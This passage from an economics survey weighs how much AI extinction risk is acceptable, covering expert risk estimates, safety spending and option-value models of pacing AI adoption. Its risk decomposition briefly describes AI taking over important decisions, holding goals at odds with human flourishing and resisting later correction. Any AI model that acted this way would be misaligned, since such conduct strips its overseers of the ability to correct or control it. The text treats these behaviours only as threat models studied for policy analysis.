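Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and find that much less risk is acceptable. They compare a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, with one where AI makes all important decisions and consumption grows by 5 to 40 percent. With growth of 30 percent, a discount rate of 3 percent and η = 1.5, their planner accepts at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. (This figure follows their table, which gives a probability of 0.0028; their text gives 0.0028 percent.) With η = 2 the limit is about 1 in 87,000, far below anything in Jones's tables.

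The gap comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence and don't match it to what people pay for safety. Their results are consistent with consumption today being about 47,000 times subsistence, so they seem to have measured consumption in dollars a year and set subsistence at one dollar. With η = 2, a person at that level has almost all the utility possible, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones's figure, based on people's behaviour, is six years. The last column of the table shows Growiec and Prettner's limit recalculated with consumption at 50 times subsistence.

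| Curvature η | Accepted risk in Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Accepted risk if consumption is 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 1.1% |

Their conclusion that curvature matters enormously still holds after this change, but the limits of a fraction of a percent do not. Their results also depend heavily on discounting. At the same growth and discount rates, their planner with log utility would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 42 years after the takeover. With η = 1.5, it would have to come at least 196 years after.

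Growiec and Prettner add two warnings that apply to Jones too. Like Barrage and Nordhaus, they warn against reading η as an attitude to risk, in this case the risk of extinction. They also warn that the people who decide may be a few company heads and politicians who are much less averse to risk than the public.

### How far estimates of p diverge

At η = 2, Jones's limits on acceptable risk run from 5 to 30 percent, and many estimates of the danger fall in the same range. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median answer was a 5 or 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was above 10 percent. A planner with η = 2 who took these answers at face value would reject AI if it brought only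 growth and accept it if it also doubled lifespans.

Growiec and Prettner list well-known people's estimates of the risk. Among the three pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI who shared a Turing Award, Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01 percent, Yoshua Bengio at 20 percent and Geoffrey Hinton at 50 percent. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it above 95 percent. Superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about three points of it. Metaculus forecasters have a reason to be optimistic, because they can't be penalized for underestimating the risk if humanity dies out.

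These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Some concern extinction alone and others include a permanent loss of human control, and the time horizons differ or go unstated. Growiec and Prettner split the probability into four steps. AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people has to arrive (p₁) and take over the important decisions (p₂). Then either its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), or they are good at first but go wrong later and the AI resists correction (p₄):

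p = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each step has a 50 percent chance, p is 19 percent. But p is also about 20 percent if AI is certain to arrive and has a 30 percent chance of taking over, a 30 percent chance of bad goals and a 50 percent chance of resisting later correction. In the second case, the best protection may be to keep people in charge of decisions. Growiec and Prettner made up the numbers for each step because they knew of no survey that had asked experts for them.

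Climate scientists also disagree widely about extremes, but they can measure the planet's energy imbalance, study ice cores and reject models that don't fit. Estimates of p rest mostly on arguments about AI systems that nobody has built yet. According to a study that Growiec and Prettner cite, experts' disagreement about p partly reflects how familiar they are with AI safety arguments. The study finds two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. A survey of these opinions shows that many informed people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure how large the danger is.

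### What uncertainty about p does

For a single decision, it doesn't matter whether p, the chance of extinction, is known exactly or is an average over uncertain estimates. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 10 percent, expected utility is the same as if it were 5 percent. A planner who thinks LeCun and Bengio equally likely to be right should use 10 percent. High estimates dominate such averages, but their effect is limited because p can't exceed 100 percent. If one adviser in twenty is sure of extinction and the others are sure of safety, the average is 5 percent. Weitzman's argument has no such limit, since a single very unlikely possibility can add any amount to the expected loss.

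Uncertainty about the hazard of extinction matters more over longer periods. If the hazard is known to be 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37 percent. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent, the average is still 1 percent, but the chance of surviving is 57 percent, the average of 100 percent in the safe case and 14 percent in the dangerous one. Over ten years the difference is small, with survival chances of 90.5 and 90.9 percent.

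Survival is also evidence about the hazard. Someone who has lived through that century should be 88 percent confident that the hazard was zero all along and expect a hazard of about 0.24 percent from then on. Ten years without a catastrophe raise that confidence only from 50 to 55 percent. Early survival therefore gives little reassurance, and the first few years of advanced AI will not settle the argument between LeCun and Hinton. Whether to wait for better evidence before deciding is a question about quasi-option value.

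Uncertainty can also make a planner more willing to risk extinction. In Jones's first model, the planner never uses the AI if the hazard is known to be 2 percent a year. Suppose instead that the hazard is either 0 or 4 percent, with even odds. A planner with log utility would then prefer a hundred years of AI use to none, despite a 49 percent chance of extinction, because people would become so rich in the safe case. A planner with η = 2 would still choose not to use the AI.

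### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Choosing between AI and no AI leaves out the option of making AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes AI will be developed and asks how much income a planner should give up to reduce the danger. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States lost about 4 percent of GDP by reducing activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head.

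The model has one period of danger, with a single chance of extinction at the end of it. Spending x lowers that chance to

p(x) = p₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)],

where p₀ is the risk if people do nothing, φ is the share of it that money can remove and α is how effective the money is. Jones's baseline is a 1 percent risk after ten years, of which half is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. After ten years, with some discounting, the rest of an average life is worth about 120 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1 percent risk is therefore worth 0.6 years of income.

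With those numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones counts only people alive today. If he also counts one future generation of the same size, the share rises to 29.5 percent.

He then ran the model 10 million times with a range of assumptions, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs, and zero in the third of runs where the risk was low and spending was ineffective. There is a good deal of evidence on the value of life but almost none on the effectiveness of AI safety spending, and nobody has shown that spending on that scale would halve the risk.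 The paper makes a strong case for finding out how effective safety spending is, but a weaker one for any particular share of GDP.

### Several catastrophes at once

Jones considers AI alone, but people also have to pay for protection against pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, use numerical examples to support Pindyck's point that the amounts people would pay to avoid separate dangers can't simply be added together. Suppose two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless people pay to prevent them, and η is 2. If there were only one, people would give up at most 33 percent of their consumption to avoid it. If they still faced the other, they would give up at most 40 percent, because they would expect to be poorer. To avoid both, they would give up at most 60 percent, which is less than the 80 percent you get by adding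 the two separate amounts.

If preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent, preventing either one alone passes a cost-benefit test. But once people have paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only 33 percent of what they have left, so they should stop there. Welfare in the model is −5 if they prevent neither, −4.73 if they prevent both and −4.62 if they prevent one.

Martin and Pindyck applied the method to seven dangers, not including AI, using rough numbers they call speculative. With a curvature of η = 2, people should prevent a major pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe, although each of the seven was worth preventing on its own. With η = 4, they should prevent the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Whether to prevent a climate catastrophe depends heavily on curvature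 because it is rare but severe in their numbers.

Extinction doesn't fit easily into this model, in which each catastrophe destroys part of consumption and people carry on afterwards. If η is above 1, losing all consumption would be infinitely bad. To include deaths, Martin and Pindyck treat the death of a given share of the population as equivalent to losing at least five times that share of consumption. This rule fails when more than a fifth of people die, because nobody can lose more than all of their consumption.

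The prospect of being poorer makes people willing to pay more to prevent a further loss, but the prospect of extinction makes them willing to pay less to prevent distant losses, as a higher discount rate would. With an AI hazard of 1 percent a year, climate damage a century from now counts for 37 percent of what it otherwise would. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent, it counts for 57 percent. Someone who believes that AI is very dangerous and that nobody can make it safer therefore has less reason to spend money on preventing distant climate damage. Making AI safer would increase the value of climate policy.

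### Do tiny probabilities justify any cost?

Critics of this reasoning object that it can justify any expense to prevent a large enough loss, however improbable. In Jones's spending model they are partly right. A risk of 1 in 100 calls for spending 15.8 percent of GDP, and a risk of 1 in 100 million calls for the same if survival is worth a million times more. At that higher value, a risk of 1 in 100 calls for about 98 percent. Someone who counts trillions of possible future people can easily reach such values.

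Jones's estimate doesn't rely on future people, because he uses the price that living people put on their own safety. With that price and his other baseline assumptions, the planner spends nothing if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24 percent. LeCun's estimate is below that threshold, so the best spending is zero. At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, it is about 5 percent of GDP if the whole risk falls within the next ten years, and zero if the risk is spread evenly over the rest of the century. Counting one future generation lowers the threshold to about 0.08 percent, and counting trillions of future people would lower it almost to zero.

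Very small probabilities can also usually be cited on both sides of an argument. If a one-in-a-billion chance that AI kills everyone counts, so does a one-in-a-billion chance that only advanced AI could save humanity from some other disaster, and nobody can say which is larger. When the estimated risk is 5 or 10 percent, the probability is no longer tiny, and the argument is about whether the estimate is any good.

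## When does irreversibility justify waiting?

A planner who weighs a loss against its probability usually relies on today's evidence. But evidence often improves and some decisions can't be undone, so it may be better to wait until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked this idea out for a piece of land that a developer could build on but never restore. They called the gain from keeping the choice open a quasi-option value. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, explained how quasi-option value relates to the value of information.

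### The value of a postponed choice

Suppose an action taken now earns 20 immediately and later either gains another 100 or loses 120, with equal odds. It can't be undone, and not acting earns nothing. Acting is worth 20 + 50 − 60 = 10 on average, so someone who has to decide with today's knowledge will act.

Now suppose the truth comes out before a second chance to act. Someone who waits gives up the 20, but can then act if the news is good and do nothing if it is bad. This earns 100 half the time, so waiting is worth 50, five times as much as acting now.

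To write this generally, let B(1) be the later payoff with the action and B(0) the later payoff without it. Then

quasi-option value = E[max(B(0), B(1))] − max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)]),

where E is the average over the possible outcomes. In the first term the planner chooses after learning the truth, and in the second before. The first term is 50 in the example. The second is 0, because without news the action loses 10 on average from then on, and the best choice is to leave it alone. The quasi-option value is therefore 50. It can never be negative, since a planner who receives news is free to ignore it.

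Waiting can be the better choice even if the news may not arrive in time or may be wrong. If it arrives in time with probability q, waiting is worth 50q, which exceeds 10 when q is above 20 percent. A study that is right 64 percent of the time is also reliable enough to justify waiting.

The size of the possible gain doesn't change the advantage of waiting, provided the whole gain is still available later. If the gain were 1,000 instead of 100, acting now would be worth 460 and waiting 500, so waiting would still be ahead by 40. Waiting gives up the immediate 20 but avoids an average loss of 60, and someone who waits still collects the gain if the news is good. The size does matter if delay destroys part of the gain. Acting now becomes the better choice once delay destroys more than 80 percent of a gain of 100, or more than 8 percent of a gain of 1,000.

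Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the method to a partly real case. In the 1970s, a search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, turned up a wild perennial relative of corn. Fisher and Hanemann imagined a government about to develop the area before anyone had found the plant. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the land would lead to a cheaper kind of corn, worth at most $6.8 billion, and a 90 percent chance that development would pay, by at most $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion for development and $0.8 billion for preservation. The quasi-option value was $0.33 billion, so developing at once was worthwhile only if it brought at least that much more in the first period than preservation did. A planner who ignored the chance of learning would have developed the land for any immediate profit. Because the probabilities are invented, the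 example shows how to do the calculation, not what the plant was worth.

### Three conditions

The argument for waiting applies only if the action is hard to undo. If the planner in the first example could cancel the action for free on hearing bad news, acting now would be worth 70, because it would earn the 20 and lose nothing later. If cancelling cost 40, acting and waiting would be equally good. At any higher cost, waiting would be better, as it is when the action can't be undone.

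For waiting to be justified, new information must also arrive before the second chance to act. An OECD chapter on the subject lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the planner in the example will learn nothing new, waiting has no benefit and the planner should act.

Finally, the information has to come whether or not the planner acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Oil companies, by contrast, usually have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. This dependent learning strengthens the case for acting now, and if acting is the only way to learn in the example, waiting has no value.

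The amount of action needed to learn matters just as much. Suppose a trial at a tenth of full scale reveals the truth. It earns 2 at once and later loses an average of 6 on the part already committed, but it keeps the average gain of 50 available. The trial is therefore worth 46, nearly as much as waiting for free information and far more than acting in full. If the trial had to be as large as the project, it would be worth only 10. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant case for environmental decisions, but insisted that this was a question of fact.

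Even when all three conditions hold, waiting is not always right. If acting earned more than 60 immediately instead of 20, the planner should act despite the risk of a permanent loss. Arrow and Fisher likewise argued in 1974 that irreversibility lowers the benefit of an action, and that the planner then compares this lower benefit with the costs in the usual way.

### Risk aversion and real options

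None of these calculations uses a curved utility function. A planner who is indifferent between a sure 10 and a gamble worth 10 on average would still wait, because waiting earns more on average. Risk aversion is a separate reason for caution that applies even when there is nothing to learn by waiting. It may lead someone to reject a gamble permanently, whereas quasi-option value is only a reason to postpone it.

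Investment theory has a similar idea. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, treats the chance to build a factory as something like a financial option, which loses its value once the owner uses it. For some years economists disagreed about whether this option value was the same as Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) shows that they differ. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the full amount that being able to wait adds to what a now-or-never choice is worth. In the example, the now-or-never choice is worth 10 and being able to wait raises that to 50, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 40.

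Confusing the quasi-option value with the Dixit–Pindyck value can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose that acting earns 45 at once, so that acting now is worth 35 and waiting is still worth 50. The quasi-option value is 50, which is larger than 35, so the planner should wait. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 50 minus 35, or 15, and because it is positive, the planner should again wait. But someone who compared the 15 with the 35 would act, because they would have subtracted the value of acting twice. Traeger adds that if a project would be worth starting later even without new information, the planner has to add the value of simply postponing it to the quasi-option value before comparing the total with the value of acting now.

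### When learning argues against caution

In the land example, the chance of learning always favours leaving the land alone. Many economists assumed the same was true of pollution, so that a society expecting better climate science should emit less in the meantime. Larry Epstein gave a general test in 1980. Let J(c, p) be the value of the best possible future if people choose c today and later believe that some outcome has probability p. Better information spreads those later beliefs more widely around the same average. Epstein's test concerns the effect on J of a small increase in c. Better information calls for a lower c if that effect is a concave function of p, meaning that its graph bends downwards, and a higher c if it is convex.

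The land example passes the test. If p is the chance of the good outcome, acting now instead of waiting changes the later payoff by 220p − 120 or by 0, whichever is smaller. At p = 50 percent, this is −10. Once the outcome is known, p is either 0 or 100 percent, so the change is either −120 or 0, with an average of −60. The immediate gain of 20 outweighs a loss of 10 but not a loss of 60.

Climate is a harder case because emissions do harm directly as well as narrowing later choices. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest global warming model meets neither Epstein's condition for more caution nor his condition for less.

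Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) model such a case in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. People consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on the total consumed over two periods, less whatever has decayed. Between the periods, scientists learn something about how toxic it is. The prospect of this learning has two opposite effects on consumption today. People expect to be better off because they will be able to adjust later, so they have less reason to make sacrifices now. But their future will also vary more with what the scientists find, and people who dislike an uncertain future tend to prepare for it by consuming less now.

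Which effect is larger depends on the utility function v. Economists measure risk aversion by A = −v″/v′ and prudence, the tendency to save more when the future gets riskier, by P = −v‴/v″. For small risks, or risks with only two possible outcomes, Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better information justifies consuming less today only if P exceeds 2A. With the utility function that climate models use, A is η/c and P is (η + 1)/c, so the condition holds only when the curvature η is below 1. At η = 1, the prospect of learning does not change how much to consume today.

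Climate economists mostly use values of 1.5 or 2 for η. On this result, a society that expects better science should emit slightly more now than one that expects none. The result compares two societies that face the same risk, only one of which will learn more about it, so it doesn't show that uncertainty about climate damage is a reason to pollute. Another problem is that η stands both for aversion to risk and for the wish to even out consumption over time. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of η from 0.1 to 100.

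They then added an irreversibility, so that people can stop adding to the stock of the toxic good but can't remove it faster than it decays. This restores part of Arrow and Fisher's argument, because people who consumed a lot early may later want to undo some of it. In a numerical example with curvature 0.5, going from no information to a signal that is right 70 percent of the time lowered the best early consumption from 10 units to 4 without the irreversibility, and to less than 2 with it. With logarithmic utility, only the irreversibility had any effect. With curvature 2, the two effects worked in opposite directions, and better information sometimes lowered consumption and sometimes raised it.

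The paper argued that the limit on removal probably mattered little for climate, since people were unlikely ever to want negative emissions. That looked reasonable in 2000, but the argument is weaker now that saving coral reefs or the Greenland ice sheet may require removing carbon dioxide from the air.

### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and some of the damage it does is permanent, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But the money spent on cutting them, for example on power stations, insulation and single-purpose machines, can't be recovered. If warming turns out to be mild, that money will have been wasted, which is a reason to wait. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described a tension between emitting too little today, to avoid permanent environmental harm, and investing too little,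 to avoid wasting capital.

An example with invented numbers shows what the balance depends on. Clean equipment costs 40. Warming will do damage of either 100 or zero, with equal odds, and people will find out which in the next period. Equipment bought now prevents all the damage, but equipment bought next period prevents only a share *a* of it, because the gases emitted in the meantime stay in the air. If warming turns out to be harmless, people who bought early can resell the equipment for a share *s* of its price.

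Buying now is worth 10 + 20s, and waiting is worth 50a − 20. Waiting is therefore better only if

a > 0.6 + 0.4s.

If nobody can resell the equipment, people should wait if a late purchase would still prevent more than 60 percent of the damage. If they can recover half the price, the threshold rises to 80 percent, and if they can recover all of it, they should never wait. The irreversibility of the damage determines a, the share of the damage a late purchase would prevent, while the irreversibility of the purchase determines s, the share of the price people can recover. There is no general theorem on which irreversibility matters more.

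The value of *a* probably varies widely across the climate system, and is likely to be higher for slow ice sheets than for coral reefs. Some of the most useful information may also come too late. The worst kind of dependent learning occurs in tipping models with a fixed but unknown threshold, where a planner finds the threshold by crossing it.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calculated how strongly sunk costs can argue for delay. His government can end emissions for good at a fixed cost that it can never recover. The harm done by a unit of pollution drifts up and down at random. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis says to adopt the policy as soon as the expected harm equals the cost. In Pindyck's model the government should wait until the harm is larger by a factor of γ/(γ − 1). If the harm has no upward or downward trend,

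γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),

where r is the discount rate and σ is the volatility of the harm, the typical size of its random change in a year.

| Volatility σ (discount rate 4 percent) | Harm needed before acting, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 3.7 |

These multiples come from the simplest version of the model, which makes two assumptions that favour waiting. It assumes that harm is proportional to the amount of pollution, so the time the gas stays in the air changes the ordinary threshold and the higher one by the same proportion and doesn't offset the case for delay. It also assumes that the government commits to its policy permanently, but real governments can repeal a carbon tax.

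### Which one is stronger?

In most models that include both irreversibilities, sunk capital matters more, though neither effect is always large. In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), Kolstad included both in a model of economic growth and found no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gases and a small one from sunk spending on abatement. Ulph and Ulph adapted an existing model of warming to include learning and the irreversibility of emissions. For most of the values they tried, the prospect of better information about damage lowered the best level of abatement today.

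Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, used a model with two periods. Sunk capital lowered the best investment in the first period and gases that never leave the air raised it, but sunk capital had the stronger effect. Letting the risk of damage grow with the amount of gas in the air, as it does in the tipping models, raised the best investment however much of the capital was sunk, but this effect was also weaker than that of sunk capital. In another model of catastrophic warming, however, the accumulation of gases had a stronger effect than investment in abatement.

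Two decades after his first model, Pindyck returned to the question of which irreversibility is more important. His answer, in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (2020), was "We don't know." He added that the possibility of a catastrophe gives early cuts an insurance value, because people are averse to risk. That value is a reason to act sooner whichever irreversibility is stronger, but he thought nobody could calculate it with any precision.

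The case for delay in the older models is weaker when dirty investment is irreversible too. A coal-fired power station is as much a sunk cost as a wind farm, and a society that puts off clean investment usually goes on building dirty equipment in the meantime. If it can't convert that equipment to another use, it should stop building it earlier. Comparing a sunk clean investment with doing nothing therefore exaggerates the advantage of waiting.

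The other is that learning has been slow. Pindyck notes that scientists' uncertainty about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet grew between the IPCC's 2007 and 2014 reports, and he thought it might not shrink much for decades. The IPCC did narrow its range in 2021, but by then the world had emitted carbon dioxide for another fourteen years. In the first example, a 20 percent chance of learning in time was enough to justify waiting. In climate policy the timing is the harder part, because the share of the damage that a late start can still prevent falls every year.

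Governments can avoid part of the dilemma by choosing measures that are easy to reverse. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. A tax that a government can lower after good news reduces emissions now without committing anyone to decades of spending. However, companies may not build expensive clean plants if they expect the tax to disappear.

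## Does waiting pay when the technology is AI?

Losing control of AI would be irreversible by definition, and even ordinary uses of AI may be hard to withdraw, which is a reason to wait if better information is coming. But it is unclear whether people could find out how dangerous AI is by studying it while they hold back, or only by building and using it. Research on AI safety may also make AI less dangerous, so a delay could reduce the danger as well as reveal it. That possibility did not arise with the wild corn in Jalisco, and it does not arise with ice sheets, since studying an ice sheet does nothing to stabilise it.

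### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out the case in which society learns simply because time passes. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy, but it may turn out to have harmful uses. With probability p there will be a disaster, which then arrives at a hazard rate λ. Each quiet year makes people a little more confident that no disaster is coming, and p falls according to Bayes' rule:

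dp/dt = −λp(1 − p).

In their numerical example, p starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year. p falls to 13 percent after ten quiet years, 8 percent after twenty and 3 percent after forty.

A disaster does damage in every sector that uses the new technology, in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some sectors can go back to the old technology, but each has a probability κ of being stuck. (Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to get rid of language models even if these harm learning.) Let Q_O and Q_N be what a sector produces with the old and the new technology, and let d be the damage as a multiple of Q_N. If the two technologies start out equally good, the sector should switch once

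Q_N − Q_O > pλκ × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)],

where g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output the sector gains this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster comes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by the loss if it does. The loss consists of the old output, forgone for ever, and the amount by which damage exceeds the new output, also for ever.

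In the example the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, half the sectors get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The formula gives these dates:

| Years until adoption by | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The least dangerous sector | 18 | 9 |
| Half of all sectors | 35 | 48 |
| Every sector | 43 | 59 |

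Adoption of the faster-growing technology should start earlier and finish later. Its damage grows along with its abilities, so a permanent net damage of 1 a year has a present value of 71 at the lower growth rate and 500 at the higher one. Delay also does less harm, because output in the distant future counts for almost as much as output now and losing a few early years matters little. Companies would adopt the technology faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on use in each sector or, if governments can't set taxes that finely, a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

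The result depends on large damage, because faster growth calls for faster adoption when damage is smaller than the new technology's output. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it doesn't cover an AI that raises growth to 10 or 30 percent a year.

The model has a bigger problem when applied to loss of control. In it, the chance and date of a disaster don't depend on how widely people use the technology, so slow adoption limits the damage but doesn't make a disaster less likely. Slow adoption helps because half the sectors can switch back afterwards, which would be impossible after human extinction. The model fits disinformation or cyberattacks much better, and Acemoglu and Lensman had such harms in mind alongside existential ones.

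### Learning by using the technology

The economist Joshua Gans starts from the opposite assumption about learning. In the model of Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, there are two periods, and a planner chooses a rate of adoption x between 0 and 1 in the first. Full use brings a benefit b per period, and if AI is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the harm comes to light in the first period with probability x. If nothing comes to light, the planner's belief that AI is harmful falls from p to

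p(1 − x) / [p(1 − x) + 1 − p].

With no adoption, x is zero and the belief doesn't change at all, so waiting teaches nothing.

Suppose b is 1, d is 4, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Full use is then worth 1 − 4p per period on average, so a planner who will never learn anything should adopt AI only if p is below 25 percent. If the planner can learn by using AI and can withdraw it later, immediate full use is worth 1 − 4p + 0.9(1 − p), which is positive if p is below about 39 percent. If p is 30 percent, for example, the planner accepts an expected loss of 0.2 now for an expected gain of 0.63 later.

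If the planner can't withdraw AI, full use risks locking in the damage. The best first-period rate, when it lies between 0 and 1, is

x = ½ + (b − pd) / [2βp(d − b)],

where β is the weight on the second period. (Gans's draft prints this formula and the reversible threshold slightly differently, but these versions follow from its payoffs.) The table compares the best first-period rates with those under learning by waiting, where harm, if it exists, has a 50 percent chance of coming to light in a laboratory whatever the rate of use.

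| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At 20 percent, a planner who can learn in the laboratory should delay adoption entirely, while one who can learn only from use should go most of the way to full adoption. At 28 percent, a planner who would otherwise refuse the technology should partially adopt it if using it allows learning. Whether caution speeds up or slows down learning can therefore reverse the advice, even when the costs, benefits and probabilities are identical.

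Gans argues that some harms appear only in use. Laboratory screening works well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same after release, but less well for technologies that change how people behave. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and have broad effects once millions of people use it. He mostly discusses harms of this sort, such as lost jobs and misinformation, and notes that worries about catastrophe concern a more general AI than today's.

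His x may be the wrong variable for catastrophe, because it measures how widely people use AI, whereas the danger of losing control depends mainly on how capable the AI is. We may learn little about a strong system from a million more users of a weak one, and the only direct test of the strong system is to build it. This resembles a climate threshold that a planner discovers by crossing it. Learning by use is a reason to move faster only if the harms it uncovers are survivable.

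### A cap on the pace

The two kinds of learning can operate together. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose level can only rise and a regulator who learns both as the level rises and as time passes. The two kinds of learning can interact. For example, a side effect may appear only after the technology has stayed at a high level for some time. A company chooses the level in each period. It knows at least as much as the regulator but cares relatively less about harms to others or gains relatively more from success.

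The regulator could tax the company, limit the final level or do something more complicated. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a cap on the level in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. She sets the cap at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information.

They prove that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, which means the highest payoff to society that the regulator can be sure of whatever the company knows and however reckless it is. The company might know nothing more than the regulator, and then no policy can beat the regulator steering the technology herself. The payoff from her own path is therefore an upper limit on the guarantee, and the cap achieves it. If the company goes up to the cap, the regulator gets the path she wanted. If it stays below, a company more tolerant of risk than society has seen a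 reason to hold back, and society gains from its restraint too.

In Gans's irreversible example with a 20 percent chance of harm, the regulator would set the cap at 69 percent in the first period, then raise it to 100 percent if no harm appeared and freeze it otherwise. When the technology has a finite number of levels, this kind of cap is also the only policy that both offers the best guarantee and gives a regulator no reason to abandon it later, so a government that can't bind its successors could still use it.

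The proof assumes that the technology is either good or bad, and that society's payoff always rises with its level if it is good and falls if it is bad. The company's payoff must be a convex function of society's, which makes the company at least as willing to gamble as society. The proof also assumes a single company with no foreign rival, which can't conceal the level it has reached, and a regulator who can enforce the cap completely. The regulator must know her own payoffs and be able to calculate her best path, which for AI requires a view on the probability of catastrophe. The theorem therefore supports a particular form of regulation but doesn't determine where to set the cap. A policy chosen for its worst-case guarantee also isn't the best on average, and a company that knows its system is safe has to wait like any other.

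Koh and Sanguanmoo don't conclude that AI companies should already have slowed down. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that this call seemed premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. That is decent evidence for learning by doing at those levels of capability, but much weaker evidence about the next levels, because we would also expect a few safe years if the danger came later.

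### State and step hazard for AI

Koh and Sanguanmoo mention a second reason to go slowly, which is to allow time to make the technology safer. Their model can include this by letting a bad technology turn into a good one at some rate. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the same reason in September 2026, arguing that slowing down could allow a year or two for safety research. If he is right, delay can be worthwhile even for someone who learns nothing about the size of the danger.

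Whether waiting reduces the total danger depends on how the danger arises. Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to AI developers. State hazard comes from running a model of a given capability. The longer the model runs, the more chances it has to act against its makers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and depends on how far capability moves. An AI developer faces both hazards at once, whereas the danger in the climate models was usually one or the other. A pause in development ends the step hazard, but the state hazard continues as long as existing models keep running.

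Let F be capability, running from 0 to 1 over the dangerous period. Before anyone does safety research, the total hazard is

∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

where h is the state hazard per month, t′ is the number of months spent per unit of capability, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability. Speed affects only the first part. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make the same separation, between risk that accrues with time and risk that accrues with progress, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026).

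Suppose the state hazard is 1 percent a month and the steps add 10 percent in total. Over 18 months the hazards add up to 0.28, which is a 24 percent chance of catastrophe. If the same progress takes 36 months, they add up to 0.46, or 37 percent. Doubling the time lowers that chance only if the research done in the extra months reduces the average hazard by more than 39 percent.

### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

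Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds a stock of safety knowledge S to this account. The hazard at any moment is

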